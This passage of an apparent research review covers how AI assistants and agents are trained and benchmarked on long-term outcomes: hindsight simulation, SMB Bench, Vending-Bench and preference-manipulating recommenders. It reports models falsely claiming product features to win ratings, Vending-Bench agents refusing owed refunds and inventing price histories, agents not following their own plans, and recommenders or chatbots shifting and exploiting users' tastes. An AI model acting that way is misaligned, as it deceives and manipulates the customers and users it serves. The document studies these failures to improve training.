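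| A | $1,860 | Yes | 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77 |
| B | $1,010 | Unspecified | −1 |
| C | $1,438 | Yes | 1,438 / 1,438 = 1 |
| Nothing | – | – | 0 |

The assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that B had 8K, and the customer bought it. The assistant trained with partial hindsight recommended C.

An assistant trained with partial hindsight can still mislead customers. Another customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the assistant said the $950 one was the only match. The customer bought it, for a utility of 0.81. A customer who later learns only that the racks adjust has no reason to complain, but full hindsight would have revealed the cheaper machine.

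### Satisfaction, utility and regret

The table gives the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, partial hindsight, small world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

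A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something without the feature they needed, yet satisfaction was almost perfect. In the third row, the 7-billion-parameter assistant's own model replaced the 70-billion-parameter one as the world model. It predicted outcomes less accurately but still brought utility above zero, which supports the argument about imperfect simulators. For restaurants and courses, immediate ratings again raised satisfaction but lowered utility, while hindsight raised utility.

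Training on immediate ratings mainly changed what the assistants said about products, rather than what they believed. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested what Llama-3-8B said about the cheapest option in each shopping scenario. When the product information didn't say whether that option had the required feature, the share of replies claiming that it did rose from 20.9% before training to 84.5% afterwards. When the information said that the feature was missing, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The paper also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. After training, its claims matched those beliefs less closely.

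Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of assistant on 200 people. Each participant had one imaginary purchase to make, asked about features and prices, and received answers the model had generated in advance. Participants rated the service, learned whether the product they had bought, if any, met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

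| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

Right after the chat, people rated the two assistants almost equally, so a company looking only at those ratings would see no reason to prefer the honest one. The difference appeared once people knew what they had bought. But the study covered only ten shopping scenarios, and nobody spent their own money.

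A separate check compared the simulated customer with real people in ten scenarios, each judged by 30 participants. It always preferred the same store as the majority, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten matches out of ten is encouraging but would not be surprising even if the true rate of agreement were 75%. Majority votes also don't show how much individual customers differ.

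### Simulating the rest of a conversation

Other researchers simulate what happens later in the same conversation. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score each reply by letting a simulated user continue the chat for a few exchanges. They do this several times and average a reward of the form

reward = task success − min(λ × length, 1) + judge's score

Length is the amount of text, λ sets the penalty for it, and the judge is another language model that rates how well the assistant engages the user. In one example, a user asks for code that splits a text file into words. The original model assumes that the user also wants to delete common words, and its code fails. The trained model first asks what the user wants, and its code passes every test. A judge that saw only each model's first reply preferred the wrong code to the clarifying question. Simulating two or three further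 exchanges reversed the ranking.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way on writing, coding and mathematics. Its maths accuracy reached 16.5%, compared with 12.5% for the original model when instructed to ask questions. In a study of 201 people writing documents, satisfaction was 17.6% higher and people finished 10.4% faster than with the original model. On a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but it also asked more unnecessary questions, and the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90% to 72%.

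Peng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO*, reward something different, the user's willingness to keep talking. They trained a simulated user on conversations between players and characters in an online game. Before each message, the simulated user signals whether it wants to continue or stop. If P is the probability of stopping, the assistant's immediate reward is

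r = 1 − min(2αP, 1)

where α starts at 1 and rises slowly, which makes the user harder to please. The final score for a reply gives 30% of the weight to this reward and 70% to the average reward at the ends of simulated continuations, which form a branching tree. The method looks five exchanges ahead at the start of a ten-exchange conversation but only one near the end. This keeps the cost down, at 39 seconds per training step against 24 for ordinary GRPO. A full tree only four exchanges deep took 145 seconds.

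### When longer conversations are not better

The two rewards can favour opposite behaviour. If a broadband agent fixes a fault in its first reply, the customer says thanks and leaves. Wu and colleagues' formula rewards the success and subtracts little for length. Under Peng and colleagues' formula, the agent receives no reward, because r is zero whenever the customer is at least 50% likely to stop. An agent that prolongs the conversation by asking for the router's details one at a time might score higher under this formula.

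Peng and colleagues warn that an agent might learn tactics such as asking pointless repeated questions and pressuring users to stay. Their stricter simulated user is meant to discourage these tactics, but it still measures willingness to continue. Their evaluation suggests that the new method made conversations longer without making them more engaging. Five experts each held 20 conversations with every model. The new method increased the average length from 4.53 exchanges to 4.95, but the experts rated it 2.77 out of 4 for engagingness, against 2.79 for the model without reinforcement learning. An AI judge preferred the new method, by 3.82 to 3.70, so automatic evaluation alone would have suggested an improvement. Long conversations may be a reasonable goal for a game character, which exists to entertain, but for an adviser they bring back the incentive that made ChatGPT's flattering update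 look successful.

### Simulated users who are easy to please

All these methods depend on simulated users behaving like real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on airline and retail customer service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and rated the service too favourably. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly, whereas people pushed back, so an assistant trained on these simulators would rarely encounter a customer who objects. More capable models were not reliably more realistic.

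In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects training. They trained one assistant with a language model instructed to play a user, and another with a model fitted to real users' messages. The first assistant scored 88.5 out of 100 with the role-playing model, but only 72.9 with the more realistic one. In a study of 283 people, participants preferred the first assistant to the untrained one just 51% of the time, no better than chance, and the second assistant to the untrained one 58% of the time.

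Wu and colleagues also used a role-playing user, but their assistant did better with real people on similar writing tasks. This may be because Suh and colleagues relied entirely on AI judges, whereas Wu and colleagues' reward for writing included similarity to a real article, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion and is therefore harder to game.

Assistants can also learn to exploit a particular simulator. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulated users who agree with an assistant's errors can teach it to seek their approval rather than do the task well. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), an agent trained with a very predictable simulated user kept earning high rewards while its performance with a different simulator fell. Making the simulated user's replies more varied reduced the problem.

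Better simulators may close some of this gap. *SimulatorArena* (2025) found that simulators with detailed user profiles could be an effective, cheap substitute for people in evaluating assistants. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (October 2026) presented simulated users that evaluate each reply from the user's point of view, and *MIMESIS* (October 2026) used a simulated user's thoughts and reactions to coach the assistant on individual replies. But a real customer's reaction in the middle of a chat still depends on what they expect to happen, so a simulator that copied it perfectly would also copy the customer's mistaken expectations.

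### From one purchase to a relationship

Shopping suits hindsight simulation because the outcome is easy to check. A product sheet shows whether a TV has 8K, for example. Advice about whether to leave a partner is harder to check, and real examples of how such advice turned out are scarce. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Some users had sent personal messages that Claude drafted and later regretted it, saying that the words weren't really theirs. The researchers found signs that users had acted against their own values in only 0.018% of conversations, which they consider a likely underestimate because people who regret following advice may never come back to say so. A world model trained on chat logs would therefore have few examples of the failures it needs to predict.

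A relationship also lasts much longer than a purchase. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping the simulation after N steps is at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With monthly steps and γ = 0.95, one month of hindsight still leaves about 90% of the largest possible difference between two policies beyond the end of the simulation. Reducing that share to 5% takes almost five years of hindsight. This is a worst case, and many bad outcomes show up sooner. But the proof also assumes that the simulated events are right. A simulator that predicts each month correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets a whole year right only 54% of the time.

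The broadband add-on would be a hard test. A customer who learns only that the new contract works would be satisfied, like the buyer of the $950 dishwasher. To capture the harm, the simulation would have to include the bill, the moment the customer notices the insurance charge, and the next conversation, in which the customer is more suspicious. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulated outcome may not be enough for multi-stage processes, and suggest simulations that develop in response to what the user does.

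## SMB Bench: language models that lose customers weeks after a mistake

A restaurant that receives too few tomatoes may not complain. It may order less over the following weeks, when nobody at the wholesaler connects the smaller orders with the short delivery. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) introduces SMB Bench, a simulated business built around this delay, to test whether language models notice it and change what they do. An agent in SMB Bench serves the same customers for 90 days, whereas the shoppers in the hindsight experiments bought once.

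### The simulated wholesaler

The agent buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler that stocks 18 to 20 items. Walk-in shoppers buy them off the shelf, and six restaurants and caterers order them at agreed prices. Each day starts at 5 a.m. with a new conversation, so the agent knows about earlier days only from the company's records and its own notes. The records don't show shoppers who found an empty shelf, so an item that has run out can look like one nobody wants.

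The agent can switch on *cover* for individual customers. If the wholesaler doesn't have enough stock to fill a covered restaurant's order, it buys the missing goods at a local market for about 2.54 times the wholesale price. Without cover, the restaurant gets a short delivery and compensation of 5% of the missing goods' value.

Each of six businesses comes in three versions. In normal quarters, short deliveries have no effect on later orders. In customer-loss quarters, the wholesaler loses two-thirds of a restaurant's orders after three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short. In supplier-shock quarters, customers react the same way, and the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable from Day 21. The agent sees the same information on the first day of all three versions, so it has to learn from experience whether its customers react to short deliveries. Researchers can also compare the versions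 to tell learning from habit, because a model that adds just as much cover in the normal quarter isn't responding to its customers.

The simulator can also restart from any morning. It repeats the recorded decisions up to that day, restores the business exactly, and then produces the same random events as before. Researchers can therefore change one decision and see what difference it makes, which the catalogue firm could never do with a real customer.

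### Why short deliveries look cheap

The score is the change in the value of the business over the quarter:

profit = sales − cost of goods − waste − compensation − running costs − charge for lost customers

The last term deducts 30% of the estimated value of orders that restaurants will not place in the next 28 days because of past short deliveries. Without it, an agent could save money by letting customers down in the final weeks.

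Suppose a restaurant orders $100 of produce a day from a wholesaler, the produce costs the wholesaler $70, and stock is always 10% short. These prices are invented, but the penalties come from the simulator. For simplicity, the restaurant reacts all at once after three weeks.

| | With cover | Short deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Daily profit, first three weeks | $19.22 | $26.50 |
| Daily profit afterwards | $19.22 | $8.83 |
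| Total over 90 days | $1,730 | $1,166 |
| Charge for lost orders | $0 | $560 |
| Final score | $1,730 | $606 |

Short deliveries yield more total profit than cover until about Day 36, so cover would look like a waste of money in an agent's first month. The closing charge counts only four weeks of lost orders, though a restaurant might otherwise have stayed for years, so customers still count in the score for well below their lifetime value.

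Cover is an expensive remedy, though. Ordering enough stock in the first place avoids both the short delivery and the emergency purchase.

### Three models ahead of a fixed rule

For comparison, Bansal and colleagues wrote a simple program called the fixed buying rule. Every morning it estimates demand from the past 14 days, correcting for empty shelves, then orders enough from the cheapest supplier to last until the next delivery, plus a day and a half. It keeps no notes and never changes its method. Another program, which follows the practices of experienced wholesalers, earned an average of $10,795 per quarter.

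Sixteen leading models attempted each of the 18 tasks three times, which produced 859 valid runs. Only three models earned more on average than the fixed rule, and all three trailed the expert program by more than $3,000. The table gives average profit per quarter for those three and some of the others.

| Buyer | All quarters | Normal quarters | Customer-loss and supplier-shock quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
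| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 | $10,145 | $6,551 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 | $9,346 | $6,881 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 | $12,545 | $4,640 |
| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 | $10,051 | $4,592 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $907 | $9,401 | −$3,340 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −$3,036 | $7,745 | −$8,426 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −$8,667 | −$117 | −$12,942 |

Claude Opus 5.5 came within $650 of the fixed rule when customers didn't react and fell almost $8,000 behind when they did. It would have looked like a competent buyer in a test with only normal quarters. Nearly all of Claude Fable 5.2's lead came from normal quarters, so its place near the top is weak evidence that it handles delayed losses well.

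The models mostly bought too little. Each of the nine that Bansal and colleagues examined closely bought between 5% and 42% less produce by weight than the fixed rule. Many stocked less than they had forecast they would need. In 107 of the 136 cases where a model wrote down a demand forecast, it stocked less than 60% of that amount. GPT-6 Astra noted that broccoli had run out seven days in a row and planned a "modest increase" in its forecast, but broccoli was then out of stock on nine of the next ten days.

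In 50 cases, after a week of shortages, GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol wrote a note to order more stock, but the model raised its orders in only eight. When the researchers replayed those episodes with the orders from the notes placed, the quarter's result improved by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

### Seeing the link and acting on it

The nine models completed 323 quarters in which customers reacted to short deliveries. In 69 of them (21.4%), the model wrote that orders were falling because of its own short deliveries. It also switched on cover for all six customers within three mornings of that note in only 12 quarters (3.7% of the 323). Grok 4.7 recorded the connection in 26 runs and never acted on it within three days.

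The other 96.3% of quarters didn't necessarily go badly. Gemini 4 Argon had full cover in place by Day 14 in every customer-loss run, and a buyer that protects everyone early may never see orders fall. It is more telling that the model promptly fixed the problem in only 12 of the 69 runs where it identified it in writing, or about one in six.

The matched quarters give a second test. Between Day 14 and Day 88, Claude Fable 5.1 raised the share of orders with cover by 13 percentage points in customer-loss quarters and by 26 points in normal quarters, so the first rise does not by itself show that it learned from losing customers. No model showed a statistically clear response to customer loss over this period. The largest difference was 20 points, for Claude Fable 5.2, with a 95% interval from −4 to 44.

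One run by Gemini 4 Argon shows how a model can work out why orders are falling. On Day 2 it switched on cover for two of its six customers. Over the next week the other four received short deliveries. When the model compared the two groups on Day 10, the covered customers were still ordering as much as before, while the other four had cut their orders by 40–50%. The covered customers served as a control group, so a general fall in demand couldn't explain the difference. The model switched on cover for the other four that same morning.

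In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 saw by Day 33 that orders were shrinking and attributed this to weaker demand outside the business. It didn't record that orders had collapsed after short deliveries until Day 71, when it switched on cover. By then, fewer than three weeks of the quarter remained.

Grok 4.7 made a related mistake with more careful reasoning. After eight days of records, it found no evidence that short deliveries reduced later orders, and decided to leave cover off until it saw demand collapse. It reached the same conclusion in the normal version of the business, where it was harmless. In the customer-loss version, the unprotected restaurants' orders fell to between 11% and 20% of their normal volume. Eight days of records can't rule out an effect that takes weeks to build up, and by the time demand had visibly collapsed, most of the damage was done.

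Early protection wasn't enough for high profits either. Gemini 4 Argon averaged only $1,501, well below the fixed rule. One reason was that the simulator rejects notebook entries above a certain length, and in 15 of Argon's 54 runs the model saved nothing for 40 days or more.

### Two training methods that failed

Bansal and colleagues then tried to teach an open model to do better. They used records from four of the businesses for training, refined their instructions on a fifth and kept the sixth for a final test.

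The researchers began with a narrow skill, reordering onions when the shelf had run out, and scored each morning's decision separately. The scores rose, but profit over the full 90 days fell. The daily score was a proxy that left out how decisions affect each other. Onions share a truck and its minimum order with other products, stock bought today can become waste next week, and money spent on onions isn't available for emergency purchases. In some early versions, the wholesaler had to refuse up to 306 cases in a quarter at its loading dock because there was no room for them.

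The researchers next tried copying good buyers. They trained an older model, Qwen3.6-35B, to reproduce 65,235 recorded actions from the 44 most profitable runs on the training businesses. The model became much better at predicting the next action. But when it took over 24 businesses on Day 60, it broke down in 17 of them, mostly because of badly formatted commands, and it never beat the buyer whose run it had taken over.

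The transcripts contained the strong models' actions but not the private reasoning behind them. GPT-6 Astra made about 26 calls a day, compared with seven for the newer Qwen model, and apparently kept track of them in reasoning that the copy never saw. Even a small error rate also adds up over so many steps. If each command has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, a run of 1,000 commands fails 63% of the time.

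### Restarting from an archived day

The method that worked better starts from archived runs. The model, Qwen3.8-27B, takes over a business partway through the quarter and makes its own decisions from there.

1. Choose an archived run by a leading model and a morning between Day 60 and Day 85.
2. Replay the run up to that morning, which restores the stock, cash, notes and customers.
3. Let Qwen continue from there to the end of the quarter, four separate times.
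4. Give a continuation a score of 1 if it finishes properly and beats the archived run's profit, and 0 otherwise.
5. Make the actions in successful continuations more likely and those in failed ones less likely.

All four continuations share the same past and the same random events, so luck earlier in the quarter can't affect the comparison. VinePPO also restarts from intermediate states, but Bansal and colleagues compare each attempt with what another buyer actually earned from that point.

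The *advantage* sets how strongly training adjusts a continuation's actions, and in which direction:

advantage = (score − average score) / average score

If one of the four succeeds, the average score is 0.25. The success gets (1 − 0.25)/0.25 = +3, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.25 = −1.

| Successes out of four | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | −1 |
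| 2 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | +0.33 | −1 |
| 0 or 4 | 0 | 0 |

Rare successes therefore count most. GRPO divides by the standard deviation instead, which would give the single success only about +1.7. The model learns nothing from a morning when all four attempts succeed or all four fail, which happened in half of the 16 groups.

In one real case, Qwen took over a customer-loss quarter from Claude Opus 5.5 on Day 66. Opus had delivered 345 kg too little by then, and its own run finished with a loss of $3,953. Three of Qwen's four continuations did no better. The fourth switched on cover for every customer on Day 82 and lost $3,693, so it received the +3. Its charge for lost customers was $226 to $398 lower than in the other three.

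A score of only 0 or 1 discards a lot of information. In another group, two continuations missed the archived profit by about $100 and received the same −1 as a crash. But rewarding dollars directly caused a worse problem. A crashed run counted as a loss of $65,000, so one crash made the other three continuations look excellent even when they had performed badly. When they were $45,000 ahead of the crash, the formula gave each of them an advantage of 45/3, or +15. Only 69% of runs finished under this method, compared with 94% under the 0-or-1 score on the same starting days.

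The training used only 64 continuations, which cost about $606 and started late in the quarter. A continuation from Day 85 covers only five mornings, far too few for a restaurant's reaction to develop, so much of the penalty for letting customers down had to come from the closing charge. Bansal and colleagues suggest starting from earlier days.

### The sealed test

Before the final test, the researchers gave both the trained and the untrained model two rules drawn from the training businesses' records. The agent should cover every customer from the first day, and it should hold no more stock than it expects to sell before the shelf price drops. Because both models received the same rules, any difference between them comes from training. Each model ran the sixth business for 12 quarters.

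| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Quarters with full cover from the first day | 83% | 100% |
| Reversals of customer protection per quarter | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters with a loss above $10,000 | 25% | 8% |
| Recognized that empty shelves hide demand | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| Average profit | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |

Training hardly changed how often the model recognized the shelf problem, but it made the model much more likely to keep its promises to customers. In its worst quarter, the untrained model received one normal onion order after a short delivery and concluded that customers didn't mind. Over two days it issued 31 commands to switch cover off. Short deliveries reached 441 kg, and the charge for lost customers was $4,177.

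The profit gain of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so the 95% interval runs from roughly −$700 to +$3,700, which is compatible with no gain. The trained model was ahead by $1,203 on the fifth business, but only because one untrained run crashed and counted as a $25,000 loss. Among completed quarters, the trained model did slightly worse.

Much of the protection for customers probably came from the written rules. In the four customer-loss quarters of the sealed test, even the untrained model made no short deliveries. About three-quarters of the difference in short deliveries came from supplier-shock quarters, where keeping promises was harder. Because people had read the records and told the model what to do, the result is a less impressive example of learning to care about later outcomes. It is still useful to a company that already knows which commitments matter and wants its agent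 to honour them under pressure.

### Promises without enough stock or cash

The trained model lost money because it kept its promises in the most expensive way, through emergency purchases at the local market. It spent $11,868 per quarter on these purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra, which made a profit of $1,969 on the same business. About 90% of the trained model's emergency spending went on goods it could have bought earlier from wholesalers, when it had the funds and the goods would not have spoiled before they were needed.

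It held less than a day's stock on average, while suppliers took 1.3 days to deliver. Bansal and colleagues suspect that their own instruction to limit stock caused this. Twelve of the 20 products drop in shelf price after two days, but they stay fresh for at least a week and restaurants pay the same price throughout. An agent that followed the instruction closely would avoid small markdowns but then pay 2.54 times the wholesale price to cover shortages.

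The unreliable supplier made this worse. It was the only one that delivered the next day, and the model kept using it despite having noted that it cancelled 15–20% of orders. Repeated emergency purchases drained the company's cash, and in five of the 12 quarters it had no money left to make them, so the restaurants got short deliveries anyway.

Protecting everyone also wastes money when customers don't react. When the researchers added the two rules on the fifth business, the untrained model's result improved by $10,616 in customer-loss quarters but fell by $9,346 in normal ones. An agent that could tell the two kinds of quarter apart early, as Gemini 4 Argon did in its best run, would avoid much of that cost.

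### Client trust in YC-Bench

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had found a similar gap in older models. In the benchmark, an agent runs a startup for a simulated year with $200,000 and eight employees, and chooses jobs from six clients. Each completed job increases that client's trust and slightly reduces the trust of the others. At full trust, a client's jobs need half as much work, so the same staff can finish twice as many. About a third of clients are traps whose jobs grow to at least three times the advertised size after the agent accepts them.

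Of 12 models, three finished with more than $1 million on average, led by Claude Opus 4.6 with $1.27 million. These three concentrated on one or two clients early and built up trust with them. Seven models ended with less than they started with, and most of those never built much trust with any client. The instructions describe how trust works, and the models can look up each client's trust level at any time, so hidden information can't fully explain these results.

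Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote itself a rule to take one job at a time, then accepted four in the next turn. Grok 4.20 correctly noted that it was running out of money, but with six days of funds left, it took a job from a client for whom it had never completed one. The most successful models wrote notes often, and Opus 4.6 rewrote its notes about 34 times per run, but it still once accepted a job from a client on its own blacklist.

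*MerchantBench* simulates a year of online selling, and its abstract likewise lists failure to respond to delayed feedback among the common problems. The best agent ended with 27.3% of the net assets that human participants achieved. *CEO-Bench* (2026) simulates 500 days of running a startup whose subscribers can cancel.

### Refunds in Vending-Bench

SMB Bench tests reliability but not honesty, because the agent never writes to the restaurants. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* comes closer to testing honesty. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, buying from suppliers by email and handling refund requests from unhappy customers. Its instructions state that only the final bank balance counts.

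Inc. describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 offered a customer a $3.50 refund, then thought it over and decided not to pay. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 set a then-record average balance of $11,182 while ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 5.5 still refused refunds and Grok 4.7 refused most of them.

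Refusing refunds may not reduce the agent's later sales in this simulation. Andon Labs writes that sales depend on factors such as the weather, the season and price, but doesn't mention how the agent has treated earlier customers. If past treatment has no effect, a refund only loses money, and an agent that looked a year ahead would refuse it just as a short-sighted one would. The refusals would then show how models behave when dishonesty carries no penalty, but not whether the prospect of losing customers would make the same models honest.

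However, high profits didn't require lying. GPT-6 Astra earned the most, averaging $15,515, and Andon Labs never caught it in a lie. Opus 5.5 invented price histories to bargain with suppliers and earned $9,235. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up deliberately, so ordinary memory errors don't explain these cases. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, far more than Astra did.

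How far this applies to a deployed agent is debatable. The instructions reward only money, and a model that recognizes a simulation may treat deception as part of a game, like bluffing at cards. But a company could easily give its real agent much the same instructions.

### What simulated customers leave out

Some models do recognize the simulation. A Chinese report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), relays Andon Labs' account of a run in which Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details from the Vending-Bench paper. The model took customer complaints for test questions and suspected that its trading partners were fake. It also placed only small orders and missed out on wholesale prices. A model that doubts its customers are real may treat them better or worse than it would treat real people.

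The restaurants in SMB Bench react only to short deliveries, following a formula the researchers chose. They don't accept apologies, warn other restaurants or stay out of habit. Bansal and colleagues based shoppers' demand on public retail data and consulted wholesalers about how the business works, but they used no company's private records. They kept only delayed effects large enough to matter, leaving out walk-in shoppers' reactions to empty shelves because these changed profits too little in their simulations. The benchmark can show how well a model copes with a given reaction, but not how strongly real restaurants would react.

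Tests with real customers have only just begun. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, $89 per business, and made no sales. The rules required easy refunds, so the models had less freedom to mistreat buyers. The 77-hour test was also too short to show whether customers would return, since even the simulated restaurants take weeks to withdraw most of their orders.

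## The case against farsighted agents: manipulation experiments and a proposal to restrict them

Bansal and colleagues wanted their wholesale buyer to give more weight to what customers do weeks later, but some safety researchers see a danger in this. Customers' later behaviour depends partly on their preferences, beliefs and expectations, all of which an agent can change. Farsighted training credits an action for what customers do later, so it also reinforces actions that change customers in ways that make later rewards easier to earn, whether or not the customers wanted to change.

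### Earning more by changing the user

Suppose a video service earns 5 points each time it shows a certain user a documentary. A conspiracy video earns only 2 today because the user isn't interested yet, but it shifts their taste, so the next one earns 9. Over two visits, showing documentaries earns 10 points and showing conspiracy videos earns 11.

| Discount factor γ | Two documentaries | Two conspiracy videos |
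|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.75 | 8.75 | 8.75 |
| 0.95 | 9.75 | 10.55 |

A short-sighted recommender shows the documentary, while one with γ above 0.75 changes the user's taste. If the user keeps coming back indefinitely, that threshold falls to about 0.43, because the service gives up reward once to change the user's taste and benefits at every later visit. A longer horizon favours manipulation here because the user stays and watches more, whereas in the add-on example it favoured honesty because customers who noticed the charge left.

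*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a starker version, in which a recommender can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. The first exposure scores −100 because Bob dislikes them, but it turns him into a believer, and each later one scores +100. The total is −100 after one step, zero after two and +100 after three. Before the change, Bob would want the system never to show him such material, but afterwards he would want it always to do so. Adding up his reactions as they occur favours whichever preference he holds for longer.

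The paper also proves a general result for a user with two possible sets of tastes and a one-way switch between them. If the average reward after the switch is higher than the best the system could get without it, a long enough horizon always makes the switch worthwhile. With a longer horizon, an agent can also learn slower kinds of influence. If changing someone's mind takes ten conversations, an agent that learns from five at a time can't learn to change it.

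### A farsighted recommender in simulation

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) make the most direct comparison of horizons in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They simulated users whose tastes drift towards what they expect the recommender to offer. Users with some tastes choose more predictably than others, so they are easier to keep engaged. The researchers trained one recommender to maximize immediate engagement and another to maximize engagement over time.

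They scored each recommender's choices against the users' tastes at that moment, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The random case stands in for how tastes would change without a recommender.

| Recommender | Value by current tastes (engagement) | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
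| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Farsighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Farsighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The farsighted recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but its choices had slightly negative value when judged by the users' original tastes. It had pushed most users towards the same narrow range of tastes. The short-sighted recommender pushed them in the same direction, but less strongly.

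The penalty lowers a recommender's reward when its choices would score badly by the other two standards. With the penalty, the farsighted recommender lost 30% of its engagement but stayed closer to the users' original tastes than either short-sighted one. Some improvement was to be expected, since the penalty uses the same measures as the table. Still, in this simulation, what the recommender was rewarded for mattered more than how far ahead it planned.

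A real company can't observe its users' preferences directly, so the researchers also tried the method with a model of users that they had trained only on past recommendations and choices. The penalty worked almost as well. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but underestimated the harm from the farsighted recommender without a penalty. It estimated the sum of the three scores at 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. The researchers had chosen a setting in which manipulation increases the recommender's reward, so the experiment can't show how often this happens on real platforms.

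The penalty is also justified only if staying close to someone's original tastes is good for them, which would be a poor assumption for a teacher or a therapist. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which version of a person should judge the outcome, and find flaws in all of them. If the person's first preferences count, a therapy chatbot may keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that the patient would otherwise have come to question. If the final preferences count, the system is free to manipulate the person, because only the changed person judges the outcome. The most cautious rule allows a policy only if every version of the person would prefer it to having no system. In Bob's case, that rule allows only doing nothing.

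Evidence from live platforms is thinner, but *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized field experiment in which a recommender made a temporary change in behaviour last. A platform's campaign to promote social good changed what people watched and clicked. The recommender learned from this and altered their feeds, and the platform remained more engaging after the campaign ended. The campaign started the change, so the experiment doesn't show a recommender learning to shift tastes for later gain.

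### When γ = 0 does not make an agent short-sighted

Setting γ to 0 does not always remove the incentive that a long horizon creates, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Their simplest test for reinforcement learning is a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns the agent half a point more now but lowers its next reward by a full point. An agent with γ = 0 should therefore always defect, and any that learns to cooperate is responding to later rewards.

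With ordinary training, agents almost always defected. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Large populations often learned to cooperate, although every learner still had γ = 0. Learners that happened to cooperate had better scores at the time of selection, so they were more likely to be copied. The effect was stronger with larger populations and more frequent selection.

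Q-learning, a common algorithm, failed even without selection. In three of five runs with γ = 0, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. An agent that mostly repeats its last move cooperates mainly after it has already cooperated, when rewards are higher, so it wrongly credits the higher reward to its current move.

The researchers also simulated a news recommender that learns to predict clicks. Showing users an article increases their interest in its topic, and users who like what they see use the service more. With selection among 20 learners, predictions became accurate sooner, but users' tastes and the mix of users also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually dominated. A recommender can become more accurate this way without getting better at predicting any individual's clicks, because the users it predicts badly have left. A sales agent could improve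 its average retention rate in the same way, by driving away its most demanding customers.

Krueger and colleagues tried rotating the learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from the changes it had made. This largely solved the problem in the simple games but did not work well for the news recommender. Companies often select among versions of a model too. If a firm trains several chatbots on immediate ratings and keeps the one whose users return most, it selects for an effect on users' later behaviour that the training did not reward. OpenAI chose the flattering GPT-4o candidate in a similar way.

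### Language models that target susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that manipulation doesn't need a long horizon. They started from a version of Llama-3-8B that Meta had already trained to be safe. In conversations of only one or two turns, simulated users gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and training made the approved replies more likely.

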